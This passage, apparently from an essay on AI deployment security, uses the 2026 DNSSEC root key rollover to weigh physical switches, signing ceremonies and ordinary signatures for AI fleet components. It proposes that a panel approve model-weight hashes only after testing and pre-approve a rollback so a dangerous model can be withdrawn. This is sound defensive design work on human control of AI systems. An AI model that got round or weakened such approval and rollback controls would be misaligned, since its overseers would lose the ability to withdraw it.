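The October change of the top key showed how long such a replacement takes. The new key appeared in the root zone in early 2025. LACNIC cites a study by Duane Wessels of Verisign in which 90% of resolvers had accepted it after a month's wait. In May 2026, ICANN (2026) warned that machines without the new key might fail to look up names. The change took place on 11 October. Four days later, ICANN said the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs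 Japan's .jp domain. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

If a tenth of the example fleet missed a key change, technicians would have to visit 2,500 servers. The visits would take 417 hours of work, or about one shift for fifty people, if the company knows which servers failed.

The last loss is local judgement. A technician at a server can notice a broken seal, an unexpected cable or a machine that someone has already altered, and refuse to continue, while people at a distant ceremony see only the file they are signing.

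### Matching AI updates to a gate

The right arrangement depends on how often a part changes and how long a correction can wait.

| Part | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Root key and first start-up code | A switch on each server | Changes are years apart, and a wrong key gives away control of later updates |
| Updatable firmware | Ordinary signatures, with release in stages | Security repairs cannot wait for visits or a ceremony |
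| Weights | A signing ceremony for each new model | One approved hash serves every server |
| Permission file | A ceremony to widen permissions, an ordinary signature to narrow them | An urgent restriction should be quick, and a new power can wait |
| Instructions shared by the whole fleet | Ordinary signatures | They change often, and a reviewer can read them |
| Local instructions and memory store | Neither | Users and the agent change them during normal work |

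A ceremony is practical for model weights because a company replaces a large model much less often than it edits instructions, and because the hash of the weights is short enough to read aloud. Some owners could manage the stricter arrangement of keeping the hash behind each server's switch. A laboratory with 100 servers for its riskiest models would need about 17 hours of visits for each new model, or roughly two shifts for one technician.

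The signers at such a ceremony would have a harder task than the DNS crypto officers, who approve a short list of keys and can verify where each one came from. A hash of 140 GB of weights identifies the file but doesn't show how the model will behave. The company has to test a copy with the same hash first and give the nine signers the results, or their approval will show only that they accepted the hash.

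The company also needs a way to withdraw a harmful model before the next scheduled meeting. It could borrow the precaution from ceremony 62 and have the signers approve a return to the previous model whenever they approve a new one. Rollback protection would normally reject the previous weights, so the signers would approve them again under a higher version number and lock that approval away. If the new model turned out to be dangerous, the company could release the approval and return the whole fleet to the previous weights the same day.
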